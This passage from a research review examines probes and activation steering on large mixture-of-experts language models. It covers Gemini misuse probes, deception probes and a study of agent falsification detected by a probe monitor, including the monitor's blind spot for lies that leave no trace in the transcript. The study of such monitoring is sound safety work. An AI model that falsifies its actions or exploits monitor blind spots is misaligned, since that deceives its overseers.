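Another possible explanation is that, at a high enough strength, the vector causes the router to select different experts whose outputs cancel its effect. Goodfire didn't measure routing, and its comparison can't separate the two explanations if its earlier models were dense. Steering DeepSeek-R1 with its original routing held fixed would test the routing explanation. Steering a dense model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would show whether the same result occurs without a router.

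Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* extended the method to Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens and used its features to change the model's reasoning as it wrote. This shows that activation steering can work at that size, but the examples don't show how often it works, how much it harms other abilities or how it affects routing.

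Evidence on individual experts is slightly more quantitative, because Salomone and colleagues' removal tests on the 218-billion-parameter Command A+ included random controls. For expert-level methods, results on small models may be a poor guide to large ones, since RICE, which was designed for very large reasoning models, transferred less well in smaller ones.

Model names can make the evidence look broader than it is. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) report deception probes with more than 90% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 variants. These variants are Llama and Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to reason like DeepSeek-R1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes and steering to study whether models represent that they are being tested, but its largest model has 49 billion parameters.

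### Probes in a commercial MoE model

Google provides stronger evidence that probes are useful on large MoE systems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family, describes the models as sparse MoE transformers. Google has not disclosed their sizes or numbers of experts, so the result can't be placed in the architecture table.

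The researchers trained each probe on short prompts and tested it on several other kinds, including code-filled prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The overall error below heavily weights false alarms on ordinary requests.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
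| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest average in a short window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The version that uses short windows of tokens performed nearly as well as the prompted language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

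The linear probe's failure on long attacks probably has little to do with the mixture-of-experts architecture. A 100-token harmful request makes up about 0.01% of an average over 900,000 tokens, and the same dilution would occur in a dense model. On short attacks, the averaged linear probe missed 13.7%, while the windowed attention probe and the prompted model each missed 8.6%. A linear probe can therefore detect most short attacks in this MoE model, though it isn't the best basis for a production monitor.

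The study has no matched dense model and doesn't examine routing, so it can't show whether the experts make probing harder. Results from developers who don't disclose whether their models use experts don't count as evidence about MoE models.

### Practical obstacles

Running only a few experts per token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the others. A trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Goodfire had to divide Kimi K2 Thinking across eight GPUs. The model's activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens took up another 33 terabytes, even after compression.

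A linear probe needs far less data than a sparse autoencoder. For a model with 61 layers and a width of 7,168, storing the last token's 16-bit activations at every layer for 10,000 labelled texts would take about 9 gigabytes. The main obstacle for an outside researcher is therefore access to hardware and software that can run the model and expose its activations.

The software that runs large models efficiently makes it difficult to collect activations. It combines tokens from unrelated requests into one batch and splits long prompts into pieces, so a researcher has to track which activation belongs to which text. It may also record a fixed sequence of GPU operations in advance, which leaves no easy place to insert a measurement. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, to copy activations out without stopping the model. One eight-GPU machine then processed 14,000 tokens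 per second. Ten such machines could finish the collection in about six hours, compared with about a year at 100 tokens per second in total.

Goodfire recorded the residual stream after the GPUs' partial outputs for the layer had been combined. The timing also matters for steering. If eight GPUs each add the vector before the software sums their outputs, the sum includes the vector eight times. A batch may also contain requests from different users, so the software has to apply the vector only to the right tokens.

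Expert-level steering can also slow the model down when experts are spread over several machines. Each expert in Kimi K2.6 normally receives about one token in 48, so forcing an expert to run on every token gives it about 48 times its usual load, and the other machines may have to wait for the one that holds it. Deactivating experts should cause less delay because the displaced tokens are spread over many other experts.

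Researchers can avoid these problems by having a more accessible model read the larger model's output. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested this approach by replaying the actions of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probing its activations at layer 27. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, but at 1% it detected only 18.9%. The 2% threshold could raise too many false alarms in long tasks. If errors were independent, about a third of runs with 20 neutral turns would have at least one. The method also can't read the larger model's internal state, so it would miss a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.
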